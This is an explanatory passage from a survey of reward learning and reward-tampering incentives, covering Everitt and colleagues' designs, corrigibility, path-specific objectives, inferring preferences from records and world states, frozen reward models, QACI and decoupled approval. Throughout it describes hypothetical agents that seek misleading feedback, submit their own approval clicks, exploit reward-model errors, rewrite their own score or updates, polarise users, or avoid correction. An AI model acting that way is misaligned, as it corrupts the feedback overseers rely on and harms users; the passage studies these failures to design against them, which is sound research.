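An appendix gives a simpler version with numbers. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, with equal probability. The agent's searches for rocks always succeed, but its searches for diamonds succeed only a quarter of the time. The fool always says "rock". The expert speaks first, and the agent then takes two actions, each either a search or a question. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it finds the kind of object named in the latest feedback.

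If the expert says "diamond", searching for diamonds twice is worth $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock is worth $0 + 1 = 1$, so the agent asks the fool, and the user gets nothing. The incentive to ask the fool grows with the number of actions. Over $n$ actions, searching for diamonds is worth $n/4$, while asking the fool and then collecting rocks is worth $n - 1$. With ten actions, these values are 2.5 and 9.

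Everitt and colleagues calculate what three other designs would make of the same two plans.

| Agent | Search for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then collect a rock | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward modelling | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Plans with its current reward function | 0.5 | 0 | The expert spoke before the fool |
| Direct learning | 0.5 | 0 | The agent knows that the fool's answer is uninformative |
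| Counterfactual reward learning | 0.5 | 0 | The default policy does not visit the fool |

All three choose diamonds here, but each relies on a different fact that the designers have to get right.

### Planning with the current reward function

An agent can infer a reward function from the feedback it has so far, predict where each policy would lead, and score all those futures with that one function. It takes the best policy's next action, then repeats the process after receiving more feedback. In the small world, the function the agent plans with gives reward only for diamonds, so the agent assigns no value to a rock, whatever the fool would say afterwards.

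The agent's forecast of its own behaviour strongly affects how it responds to feedback. If it foresees that new feedback will change its reward function and therefore its later actions, it has a reason to prevent the change, as with the far-sighted agent discussed under *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. In a variant of the grid where the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it their opinions, such an agent first runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it adopts that one's opinion and from then on runs only from the other.

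In the diagram, the path behind this motive goes from an action to later feedback, then to the agent's later action, and then to the reward. Because the later action serves a different reward function, the diagram has to treat it as another agent's. The second rule for reading diagrams, that a path through the agent's own later action leaves only a motive to gather information, therefore doesn't apply.

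Everitt and colleagues remove the motive by having the agent plan as if its current reward function will never change. The agent is then wrong about itself, but because it expects feedback to make no difference to its future behavior, it has no reason to seek or avoid feedback. In the grid, it may wander until it meets either adviser by chance. This serves the user if the agent is more likely to meet the expert first, so Everitt and colleagues advise designers to make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback.

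The method also requires the agent to be able to evaluate a situation with its reward function before reaching it. Learning from experience which situations were followed by reward isn't enough, because an agent that has once stumbled into tampering and seen its reward rise may learn a model that predicts high reward for tampering, and plan to tamper again. Some training methods may also give an agent an accurate picture of its future self by accident. SARSA may do so because it learns the value of the actions the agent will really take, whereas Q-learning may not because it learns the value of the best available actions.

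The drawback of an agent that scores the whole future by its present reward function is that it is indifferent to correction. Suppose that function counts diamonds, and the agent can start a process that makes diamonds and that nobody will be able to stop. The agent would start it even if it understood that its user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change the reward function once there are more. It would not resist the user's correction, but by then the correction would be useless. Everitt and colleagues therefore call such an agent only *weakly corrigible*. A *strongly corrigible* agent would also keep the channel for corrections working and avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user might later regret. For a weakly corrigible agent to behave this way, its reward model would have to be accurate enough, at every stage, to reject any plan that takes control away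 from the user.

### Direct learning

Direct learning is closer to the cooperative game. The agent's reward comes from the intended reward function, written $\theta_*$, which the agent never observes. The designers give it a prior $P(\theta_*)$ and a *likelihood*, the probability of each piece of feedback $d$ given the intended reward function and the situation. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to the states $s$, the feedback and its own actions $a$:

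$$P(\theta_* \mid s, d, a) \propto P(\theta_*)\, P(s, d \mid \theta_*, a).$$

To judge a policy, the agent simulates the states and feedback the policy would produce. It works out what it would believe about $\theta_*$ given all the real and simulated data, and scores the simulated states by those beliefs.

It would be easier to program the agent to form its best estimate of $\theta_*$ from the real feedback and score every simulated future by that. But Everitt and colleagues warn that this produces the previous design by mistake. Suppose an agent in the small world has no feedback yet, can ask one free question, and then has time for one search. Collecting a rock without asking is worth 0.5, because half of all users want rocks. If it asks the expert and does as it is told, it can expect

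$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625.$$

A direct learner values asking the question at 0.125. An agent that scores everything by its current estimate values a rock at 0.5 whether or not it asks, so the answer has no value to it.

The direct learner also handles the diamond-making process better. If it can predict that its user will object after a million diamonds, it can treat the predicted objection as evidence about $\theta_*$ now, which gives it a reason not to start the process.

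No policy can change what the agent expects to believe about $\theta_*$, as with any Bayesian belief about a fact. The 2021 version of the work calls this property uninfluenceable, but in Armstrong and colleagues' terms it is unriggable, which is weaker than uninfluenceable. The difference in wording doesn't matter for direct learning, which has both properties, but it could mislead someone who applied the 2021 description to the chess player that swaps its reward functions.

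In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues claimed that direct learning and counterfactual reward learning give an agent no incentive to tamper with feedback. They did not count a motive to make feedback more informative as tampering, and thought it typically desirable. In the 2021 version, they acknowledged that this motive might itself lead to harm, such as when an agent forcibly interrogates its user.

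How far such an agent would go depends on what it already believes. If it gives a high probability to reward functions that penalise interrogation, it will weigh the harm against the value of the information. In the small world the expert's answer is worth 0.125, so an expected penalty of 0.2 for getting it would stop the agent. But the information may be worth far more to an agent that has a lot to do and is very unsure what people want, and nothing in the diagram limits that value.

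### A likelihood that no data can teach

Direct learning has a more basic weakness. An agent can usually learn the probability of an observation, such as finding diamonds, by counting how often it occurs. But to learn how often the fool is right, it would have to compare the fool's answers with $\theta_*$, which it never observes. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designers have to supply the likelihood.

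More answers don't help the agent decide whom to believe. Suppose it has worked for a hundred users. The expert said "rock" for 50 of them and "diamond" for the other 50, and the fool said "rock" every time. Tastes may vary and the expert may be reporting them correctly, or everyone may want rocks, in which case the fool is right and the expert is answering at random. Both explanations predict the same answers with the same probabilities, so the agent's choice between them depends on its prior.

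Everitt and colleagues consider what goes wrong if the designers mistakenly build an agent that trusts the expert and the fool equally. Suppose the agent thinks each of them is right nine times in ten, the expert has just said "diamond", and the agent has one search left. Looking for a diamond is worth $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$, and collecting a rock is worth 0.1.

If a second opinion costs nothing, the agent will ask the fool. It thinks the fool will agree with the expert 82% of the time, in which case it will look for a diamond with more confidence. In the other 18% of cases the two answers cancel out, leaving each kind of object at 0.5, and the agent will collect a rock because rocks are easier. This plan is worth

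$$0.81 \times 0.25 + 0.09 \times 1 = 0.2925,$$

where 0.81 is the chance that the user wants diamonds and the fool says so, and 0.09 the chance that the user wants rocks and the fool says so. The real fool says "rock" every time. The agent therefore always ends up with a rock, and a user who wants diamonds loses the quarter chance of getting one.

This agent has no tampering incentive. It wants to know what its user prefers and goes to the fool for information. An agent that knows he is a fool has the same diagram, because both diagrams have an arrow from the situation to the feedback, and the arrow doesn't specify the likelihood.

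The guarantee also requires the agent to use the same probabilities to predict feedback and to interpret it. Engineers might well train one model to predict what people will say and write the rule for interpreting it by hand. The trained model would soon learn that the fool always says "rock". If the rule still treated every answer as true, asking the fool before the only search would be worth 1 and asking the expert 0.625. The agent would then have the same incentive as the standard agent, although each half of the system might look reasonable by itself.

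Outside a gridworld, feedback can mislead a system in many more ways. Everitt and colleagues imagine a system called AIgov that runs a city and learns what the citizens want from their clicks on a website. While improving the site, it accidentally discovers that it can submit clicks of its own, and soon it approves of everything it does. A direct learner with a correct likelihood would ignore its own clicks, but its designers would have had to describe how clicks arise in enough detail to cover this possibility.

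Counterfactual reward learning, in which a default policy determines the feedback that counts, relies on the designers' model in a different way. In the 2019 algorithm, the agent infers $\theta_*$ from real feedback, uses it to simulate what people would have said under the default policy, and passes the simulated answers to an ordinary reward model. The agent therefore needs the designers' model only to predict people's words. If the meanings of "wants rocks" and "wants diamonds" were swapped throughout that model, the agent would still predict the right words and so reach the right reward function. People could also test these predictions by running the default policy and listening to the answers, whereas no experiment reveals $\theta_*$. But the ordinary reward model still treats the simulated answers as true, so a default policy of asking the fool would mislead the agent, just as a default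 policy of asking the leading question misled the household robot.

Since the three designs fail for different reasons, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining them and letting each vote on or veto the others' plans. They also suggest a mixed design, in which a direct learner plans as if its likelihood would never change, as the simpler agent does with its reward function. It would then have no motive to stop people from correcting mistakes they notice in the likelihood. Despite their different assumptions, the three designs could still fail together, because a single misunderstanding about whom to trust could affect the likelihood, the default policy and the choice of who gives the first feedback.

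### When the model leaves out the truth

A direct learner seems to have an excellent reason to obey an instruction to stop. The person knows more about $\theta_*$ than the agent does, so the instruction is evidence that carrying on would be bad. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) contains counterexamples, in which a mistake in the reward functions that the programmers supplied takes this reason away. (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

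The household robot from earlier sections illustrates the problem. Its designers gave it two candidate reward functions, one that gives 10 for a tidy house and one that gives 1 for a meal. Both give 0 for keeping still, which is what its owner wants because she has a migraine. If the robot assigns probability $p$ to the first function, tidying has an expected value of $10p$ and cooking $1-p$. At least one of these is above zero for every $p$, so however often and clearly the owner says "stop", she can change $p$ but can't make keeping still the best choice.

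The robot updates correctly on what she says, but it can't arrive at her plain meaning because neither of its two candidates rewards keeping still. It isn't resisting her to protect its goal. Adding a third candidate that does would solve this case, but only if the designers had thought to include it. An off switch that works regardless of what the robot infers doesn't require that foresight, although a capable robot whose model gives stopping no value might have a reason to disable it.

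Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) is the standard argument against expecting an agent to avoid such mistakes by learning a full model of the person, including how the person errs. What people do depends both on what they want and on how they go about getting it, and an observer sees only the resulting behavior.

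The difficulty is easy to see in a common model of imperfect behaviour, in which a person picks action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda R(a)}$. The number $\lambda$ measures how rational the person is. At $\lambda = 0$ the person acts at random, and the larger $\lambda$ becomes, the more reliably the person picks the best action. Now reverse the signs of both $\lambda$ and $R$:

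$$e^{\lambda R(a)} = e^{(-\lambda)(-R(a))}.$$

Watching a person, for however long, is not enough to determine what she wants, because conflicting explanations can fit her behavior equally well. Someone who cooks dinner might want dinner and be fairly good at getting it, hate dinner and be fairly good at doing the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing and cook out of habit.

Preferring the simplest theory that fits, as scientists often do, is little help here, because the first two accounts differ by a pair of minus signs and the third doesn't need a reward function at all. People reject the second and third accounts immediately because they already believe that others mostly want what they try to get. Designers can build that belief into the agent, for example by ruling out negative values of $\lambda$, but it is then an assumption about people, not something the agent has learnt.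 Everitt and colleagues accept the general point, and note that where feedback can be corrupt, it may be impossible to learn what a user really wants, however much data the agent has and however clever its algorithm is.

This result limits what data can establish without assumptions, but it doesn't imply that reasonable assumptions work badly. In the office-supplies game, the robot learns a lot from one action because it knows how the human chooses. The result mainly affects claims that a learner could do without such knowledge.

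### Removing one path from the objective

Interpreting feedback correctly requires a model of the person's values. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) looked for a method that would work where nobody can write such a model down. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are delicate because ranking them may be unethical, and a designer who tried might do it badly. The physical machinery that computes an agent's reward is also delicate. Designers know what state they want it in, but once an agent has altered it, the reward it computes may no longer penalise the alteration.

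Their method leaves the environment alone and changes what counts towards the agent's score. Let $Z$ be the delicate part of the world, $a$ the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action, and $\pi$ the policy that the agent expects to follow later. The agent maximises

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, a,\, Z_{\bar a}},$$

the total reward if it takes action $a$ while $Z$ develops as it would have done after $\bar a$. The effects of $a$ that reach the reward by other paths count in full. Those that pass through $Z$ don't count, and the agent therefore has no incentive to control $Z$.

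Suppose a recommender shows a user one post today and another tomorrow, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. An informative post today gets 5 clicks and doesn't change the user's opinions, leading to 5 clicks tomorrow. A provocative post today gets 4 clicks but makes the user's opinions more extreme, leading to 9 clicks tomorrow. An ordinary agent chooses the provocative post because its total reward is $4 + 9 = 13$, compared with $5 + 5 = 10$ for the informative post. If the informative post is the default, a path-specific agent evaluates both posts using the 5 clicks it would get tomorrow if the user's opinions hadn't changed. The provocative post then scores only $4 + 5 = 9$, so the agent chooses the informative post, which still scores 10.

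Now suppose the provocative post gets 6 clicks today. The path-specific agent compares $6 + 5 = 11$ with 10 and shows the provocative post. The user's opinions become more extreme, just as they would have under the ordinary agent. The path-specific agent's objective neither rewards nor penalizes this change. When the agent plans the next day's post, it starts from the opinions the user has by then, so earlier shifts become part of the new default and can add up.

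This also requires an assumption that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*, which is that side effects are unlikely to do harm when nobody is aiming for them. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people hear influences from many directions and can think for themselves. But a recommender that sends the same kind of post to millions of people every day might still push them consistently in one direction, if the posts that get clicks today happen to be provocative. Finding ordinary behaviour that harms a system shows that it is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues regard proving stability as an open problem. They also point out that several earlier methods had relied on stability without acknowledging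 it.

Work on intention draws a similar distinction between aims and side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. By that definition, the path-specific recommender never intends to make anyone's opinions more extreme, even when it does so.

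Farquhar and colleagues present their framework as a generalisation of several earlier proposals, including the work of Armstrong and colleagues on learning a reward function online, where the delicate variable is the reward function that the agent will learn. The framework also handles the case of a chess player that swaps its two reward functions before a coin toss decides its side. It uses the actual result of the coin toss to work out which reward function the agent would have had by default. After heads, the agent plays white and is scored on white winning whether or not it made the swap, so swapping gains it nothing. Armstrong's 2019 formula for ignoring a banned variable keeps only the default probabilities of the two reward functions. Both are one half with or without the swap, so under that formula the agent would still swap and lose on purpose.

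Keeping the same background events makes the objective hard to measure. An experimenter who shows a user the provocative post can observe her clicks and opinions afterwards, but not the clicks she would have made if she had seen the post and her opinions had developed as they would have without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step, so the designers need a causal model of how opinions and clicks develop. In the example with 4 clicks today, suppose the model attributes tomorrow's 4 extra clicks to a habit of visiting the site rather than to the change in opinions. The agent will then count them, compare 13 with 10, and provoke the user after all.

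## Values inferred from data fixed in advance, 2017 to 2026

Path-specific objectives depend on a causal model of how people respond to the agent. Designers can do without this model if they fix the evidence about people's values before the agent acts. The evidence may be a record of what people did, the state they left their surroundings in, or judgements they gave for this purpose. Designers can also commit in advance to a procedure that will produce the evidence. They must still make an assumption about how the evidence relates to what people want, and the agent can usually still affect something that matters.

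### Records of past behaviour

Suppose the household robot's owner wrote in a notebook each evening, for five years before the robot arrived, whether she wanted a tidy house or a meal. If designers tell the robot to maximise whatever reward function a program fits to the notebook tonight, the robot gains by writing "tidy" on every page. If they instead define the goal as what she wanted when she wrote the entries, changing a page does not change the goal and only destroys evidence the robot could have used. The robot might still burn the notebook for heat after reading it, because it would then have no reason to protect it.

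The notebook affects the reward only through the robot's own later choices. Under Everitt and colleagues' rules for reading causal diagrams, the robot therefore has only one motive to influence the notebook, which is to make it more informative. The robot might restore faded pages, or force open a locked drawer to find an older notebook.

This argument fails if somebody else acts on the notebook. Suppose the owner's sister compares the robot's work with the entries and switches the robot off when they don't match. This creates a path from the notebook to the reward through the sister, so the robot may gain by rewriting the entries. Keeping a copy for her that the robot can't reach would remove that path.

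Fixing the record does not settle how to read it. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person on record was acting almost optimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what a program can infer from someone who was still finding out what she liked, such as a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. In the simplest case, she makes $T$ choices $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and sees the reward $R^*(a_t)$ of each, while the program sees only the choices. Her *regret* is what she missed by not choosing the best option every time:

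$$\max_{a^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^*(a^*) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^*(a_t).$$

She is a *no-regret* learner if her average regret per choice shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. A program can then find her best option by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. If her regret after $t$ choices never exceeds $f(t)$, the program's total regret is at most $1 + f(T)$.

But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no program can guarantee learning how much such a person values the *other* options. Suppose a viewer values thrillers at 1 and happens to choose them from the first evening on. Her regret is zero and her record is the same whether comedies are worth 0.9 to her or nothing. Any guess about comedies is therefore wrong by at least 0.45 in one of the two cases, however long the record is. This error is harmless if an assistant only picks films, but it matters if the assistant has to weigh a slightly worse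 film against, say, a lower price.

A program can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes of a known kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person whose estimates of the rewards converge on the true ones, and who chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$, the model of imperfect choice from the previous section. They prove that a program can recover her rewards by matching how often she chooses each option, provided it knows $\lambda$ and the sum of the rewards. If she watches thrillers on 73% of evenings and comedies on 27%, and $\lambda = 1$, the difference in reward is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. If the program wrongly assumed $\lambda = 2$, it would infer half that difference from the same choices.

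Early exploration matters less as the record grows. If the viewer had spent her first 20 evenings choosing at random, the estimate would be about 0.78 after 100 evenings and 0.98 after 1,000. This gives designers a reason to keep the record open longer, but once a film service starts making recommendations, her choices partly reflect them. If designers close the record on the day the service starts, the service can't influence it, but a viewer who had just begun to explore will have left very little to learn from.

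### The state of the world as people left it

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that a robot usually arrives in a place people have already arranged to suit themselves, which gives it evidence of what they want even if nobody recorded their behavior. In their main example, Alice tells a new robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it to avoid a vase on the way. Alice has been walking about the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she probably took care not to break it.

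Let $s_0$ be the state that the robot finds, and suppose Alice had been acting for $T$ steps before that. Her reward in a state $s$ is $\theta^\top f(s)$, where $f(s)$ lists features such as the number of broken vases, and $\theta$ gives the weight she attaches to each. If the robot had seen her whole sequence of states and actions, it could have calculated how probable that sequence was for each $\theta$. It has seen only the last state, so it adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end there:

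$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \in H(s_0)} p(\tau \mid \theta),$$

where $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions, and $H(s_0)$ is the set of those that end in $s_0$.

The robot then picks the weights that make the observed state most probable:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta).$$

In their experiments, Shah and colleagues also include a prior over the weights.

An intact vase can be strong evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose she has crossed the room ten times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would walk into it on half of all crossings. The vase would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving if she didn't care, and would certainly survive if she always avoided it, so finding it intact is about a thousand times more probable if she cares. If her usual route never came near the vase, it would survive either way, and the robot would learn nothing about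 whether she cares.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds. In the room just described, the robot inferred a penalty for broken vases and reached the door without breaking one. It also inferred a small reward for standing on carpets, which Alice hadn't intended, because most of the routes that explained the observed state crossed a carpet. In another room, the vase was far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. The robot inferred almost no penalty for breaking the vase and broke it. When Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting position, the robot considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase.

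The method can also reveal what people want done. In another environment, a toy train stops running if it goes ten steps without a new battery. Alice began with two batteries. When the robot arrives, the train is running and one battery is left. She mentions only the purple door in her instruction. The robot infers that she wants the train to run, so it delivers the last battery and otherwise stays at the door. Under two alternative methods, which penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, the robot lets the train stop because using up the battery counts as a harmful change.

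To make these inferences, the robot needed to know how the world works, which features might matter, and roughly how long Alice had been acting. When it greatly overestimated this time, it still inferred what not to do, since a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence that it shouldn't be broken. But it became worse at inferring tasks. In an orchard where Alice had put two apples in a basket, a robot that assumed she had been there for 100 steps inferred that she didn't care much about apples, because she could have picked many more.

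If designers compute $\theta^*$ once from the state that the robot finds on arrival, the robot can't influence the result, because that state is already fixed. The robot can influence it if they repeat the calculation on later states as though Alice had produced them. A robot that had broken the vase would then conclude from the broken vase that she didn't mind. A home where another robot worked before has the same problem from the start, since its state partly reflects that robot's goals.

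The inferred reward function usually favours keeping things as they are, because the observed state tends to score highest. Shah and colleagues therefore add the explicit instruction to the inferred reward, with a weight they have to tune, and acknowledge that the two will often conflict. The method can also miss things that people value but never brought about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which exists in spite of human action, so the method would not infer that anyone wants it.

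Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a very small world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the method to simulated bodies with continuous movement by training neural networks to run time backwards. One network guesses which action led to the present state, and another guesses the state before it. Together they generate plausible pasts that end in $s_0$. The program then goes to the beginning of each of these pasts and simulates forwards what someone with the current estimate of $\theta$ would have done. The estimate moves in the direction

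$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t')\Big],$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features that another network has learned. If the current estimate says that Alice wants broken vases, the forward simulations break the vase, but the backward ones can't, because they have to end with it intact. The update then lowers the reward for a broken vase and raises it for an intact one.

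Lindner and colleagues took their input states from agents they had already trained, so no person's values were involved. An agent trained on the true reward for running forward with a two-legged body called a half-cheetah scored 13,236. The new method learned to score 4,591 from one state of that agent's run and 6,917 from ten. A much simpler method, which only rewards similarity to the observed states and doesn't simulate the past, did about as well at running forward, though its averages varied widely between runs, and far better at running backwards. Simulating the past mattered for a less obvious skill, balancing on the front leg. From a single state of the body in that position, the new method learned to balance and hop slowly forward, though it sometimes fell over, while the simpler method learned nothing similar.

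The backward networks were difficult to train. The method also treats the state as the work of one person, although most homes and cities result from many people constraining one another. A state may reflect what someone had time to do rather than what they wanted. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it.

### Frozen datasets and reward models

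Designers who can't rely on evidence people happened to leave behind can ask them for judgements, fit a reward model to those judgements, and freeze both the dataset and the model before optimising a policy. This separates learning from acting, as described in the first section, but optimisation takes the policy into situations that the dataset didn't cover, where nobody has checked the reward model's predictions.

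Suppose the household robot compares plans using a frozen reward model. The model scores ordinary plans correctly, at values spread evenly between 0 and 10. One plan in a thousand exploits an error in the model and scores 20 but is worth nothing to the owner. The robot draws some number of plans at random and carries out the highest-scoring one.

| Plans compared | Chance of finding an exploit | Average true value of the chosen plan |
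|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.1 |

The reward model is the same in every row. With 30 plans, the search mostly finds good ordinary plans, but with 5,000 it almost always finds the error. The average score under the model rises throughout, from about 5 to nearly 20, so designers who watched only that score would see steady improvement.

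Collecting new labels would help. If people rated the plan that scored 20 as a 0, the next version of the model could correct the error. A single label might be enough if every exploit had the same cause, but fifty unrelated errors could take fifty rounds. People would also have to recognise the fault, which the judges of the robot claw failed to do because they couldn't see it on camera. New labels correct the model in the situations the policy reaches, but they also let the policy influence the feedback again. Designers can reduce this danger by freezing the model during each round and making sure the agent doesn't plan for the next round.

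Lindner and colleagues ran into problems with both coverage and over-optimisation. Their networks learned from random movements, in which an upright pendulum falls over almost at once, so the network that ran time backwards never learned what a balanced pendulum looked like. For this task they had to add data from an expert that kept it balanced. Because an agent can often exploit a learned reward model if it optimises it for long enough, they would also have preferred to test the policies that their method learned while inferring the reward. That would have taken too much computing, so in the main comparison they fixed the inferred reward function and trained a new policy on it for much longer. With a one-legged body called a hopper, the resulting policies hopped but often fell, possibly because states taken from a skilled hopper contain little evidence of how bad falling is.

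Freezing a reward model also prevents only the tampering that works through feedback. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A capable agent might use such a bug to set its score directly, without changing anyone's judgement of how well it plays. Everitt and colleagues also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update to get maximum reward all the time. To keep a reward model frozen against such agents, designers have to secure the dataset, the computer that holds the model, and the update channel.

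### Procedures committed in advance

People may not know the answer to a question about values when they start the agent, but they can commit to how they will answer it. They might seal a question, name a panel of nine people and set the date of its vote. This fixes the procedure but not necessarily the result. The verdict is already on record if the panel votes before the agent starts, but if it votes afterwards, the agent may be able to influence the members. When opinion is divided five to four, it has to sway only one of them. Designers can isolate the panel, or define the goal as the verdict the panel *would* have reached without the agent, which the agent then has to predict.

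Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took the second approach to an extreme by defining the goal as what a hypothetical process of very long human deliberation would produce. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would work it out. Christiano didn't consider this goal an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified one that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

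One worry about such definitions is that the people in the hypothetical process might reason about the AI system that will act on their answer. The system's dispositions could then influence their decision, even though it can't send them anything. A possible reply is that the system has no control over a process that takes no account of it. But this depends on the people deliberating without considering the system, which the definition alone can't guarantee.

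Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, ties the hypothetical deliberation to a real event. It works as follows.

1. Before it does anything else, the AI system generates a large file of random data, called the question, and sends it to a person's computer.
2. The person opens the file, thinks for a day, and sends back a file with an answer.
3. Only then does the rest of the system start, with a goal that depends on what the person *would* have answered if the file had contained a different question.

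The random file is a placeholder. The system might try to infer what the person would have written if the file had contained a request for a mathematical definition of human values. One day is very little time for this, so the person may instead write notes and questions for a second hypothetical day, when the file contains them. The chain continues until one answer begins with an agreed phrase, followed by the finished definition. The person's actual day is over before the system can act, so the system can't pressure the person into an easier answer.

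But the system has to identify that day among everything that has ever happened. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* does this with a pair of programs. One divides a complete state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts a different file into the same surroundings. The formula covers all such pairs, gives more weight to simple, fast ones, and searches for the answer in the futures that follow from the changed file. They require each answer to carry a long signature computed from its text and the question, so that a stray file is unlikely to be mistaken for an answer.

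*QACI the problem of blob location* distinguishes two ways the search can fail. Programs may pick out something meaningless, so that changing it produces garbage. According to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, this will happen in the vast majority of worlds, and the hope is that the correct cases will agree enough to outweigh the noise. The more serious failure is that an AI system, or anyone else with enough resources, might fill the future with fake questions and answers that are easier to find than the real ones.

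A small share of fakes could be enough. In the formal version, each located answer leads to a rule that scores the system's possible actions from 0 to 1, and one option is to average these rules. Suppose the real answer gives action A a score of 0.6 and action B a score of 0.5, and the fakes give A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. If the fakes have a total weight of $w$, the system chooses B whenever

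$$0.5(1-w) + w > 0.6(1-w),$$

that is, whenever $w$ is above 1/11, or about 9%. Leake and Persson suggest that a bargaining rule might resist such pressure better than an average. They also restrict the search in time. The system must find one piece of identifying data from before the question and another from after it, and the formula favours the earliest matching events. Fakes made after the system starts should then count for very little, if the system can establish when it started. If it can't, an action taken today may change which past the formula picks out, although the past itself hasn't changed.

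Even if the system finds the right person, it still has to work out what that person would have written. *To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning* argues that no computer inside the universe can reproduce the past exactly, however intelligent the system running it, because tiny unknown differences quickly grow into large ones. A defender of QACI replied that exact simulation is unnecessary, since people can judge some thoughts more likely than others even when they can't know for certain what a neighbour was thinking at noon yesterday. A capable system could refine such guesses and choose actions that do well on average across them, the defender argued. The critic accepted that the formal proposal doesn't break in the way the post had claimed, but still denied that anyone could ever reconstruct the past in full detail.

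The reply is convincing for a question on which most plausible versions of the person would agree. It is less reassuring for a long chain of hypothetical days, because each day starts from the notes of the one before. If the system had an independent 1% chance each day of mispredicting something important, it would get through 100 days without such an error about 37% of the time. The person might notice and correct some mistakes on a later day, but others could affect how the person judges all the later notes.

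QACI also gives one person a great deal of power. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, a 2023 post about the research organisation where Leake and Persson worked, accepts this in exchange for a target that is easier to specify than a concept such as "diamonds". If the person wanted the universe filled with diamonds instead of anything people usually value, the system would pursue that. The person could also use the answer to define a goal that depends on what other people say later, but the system could then influence those people.

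## Feedback separated from the action in trained systems, 2020 to 2026

Evidence fixed in advance, such as a frozen reward model, can't cover situations that nobody foresaw, so many systems keep collecting feedback while they train. Designers can still weaken the link between what a system does and the score it gets. In one method, people give feedback on a different action from the one the system carries out. In another, they judge each step by what they expect to follow from it, and the actual results never change that judgement. Both fit into ordinary reinforcement learning and need no explicit model of human values.

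### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn from *approval*, a supervisor's numerical rating of how desirable an action is, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already accounts for those consequences, the agent only has to maximise the approval of its next action, which is called *myopic* optimisation. But if the agent acts before the rating arrives, the action can distort its own rating. The supervisor could prevent this by rating every proposed action before the agent takes it, but then the agent would have to wait for a person at each step.

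*Decoupled approval* avoids the wait. In each state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, the query $k$. The supervisor's true approval is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent receives a possibly corrupted number $\tilde d$. It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ that define its policy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

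The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the direction to move $\theta$ to make $k$ more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The higher the rating, the more the update raises the probability of $k$. If the agent always asked about the action it took, so that $k = a$, this would be the ordinary *policy gradient* method. Uesato and colleagues compare their design to the counterfactual oracle, which never learns from an answer that somebody has read.

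An appendix to their paper contains an example with two actions, which can be called "work" and "press". The supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing, but pressing a button adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. An agent that asks for a rating of the action it takes sees a 1 after working and a 10 after pressing, so it learns to press.

If a decoupled agent chooses each action half the time, the four combinations of action taken and action queried are equally likely. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of pressing and $\alpha = 1$, the gradient is $+0.5$ for a query about pressing and $-0.5$ for a query about working.

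| Action taken | Action asked about | Rating received | Change in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Press | Press | 10 | +5 |

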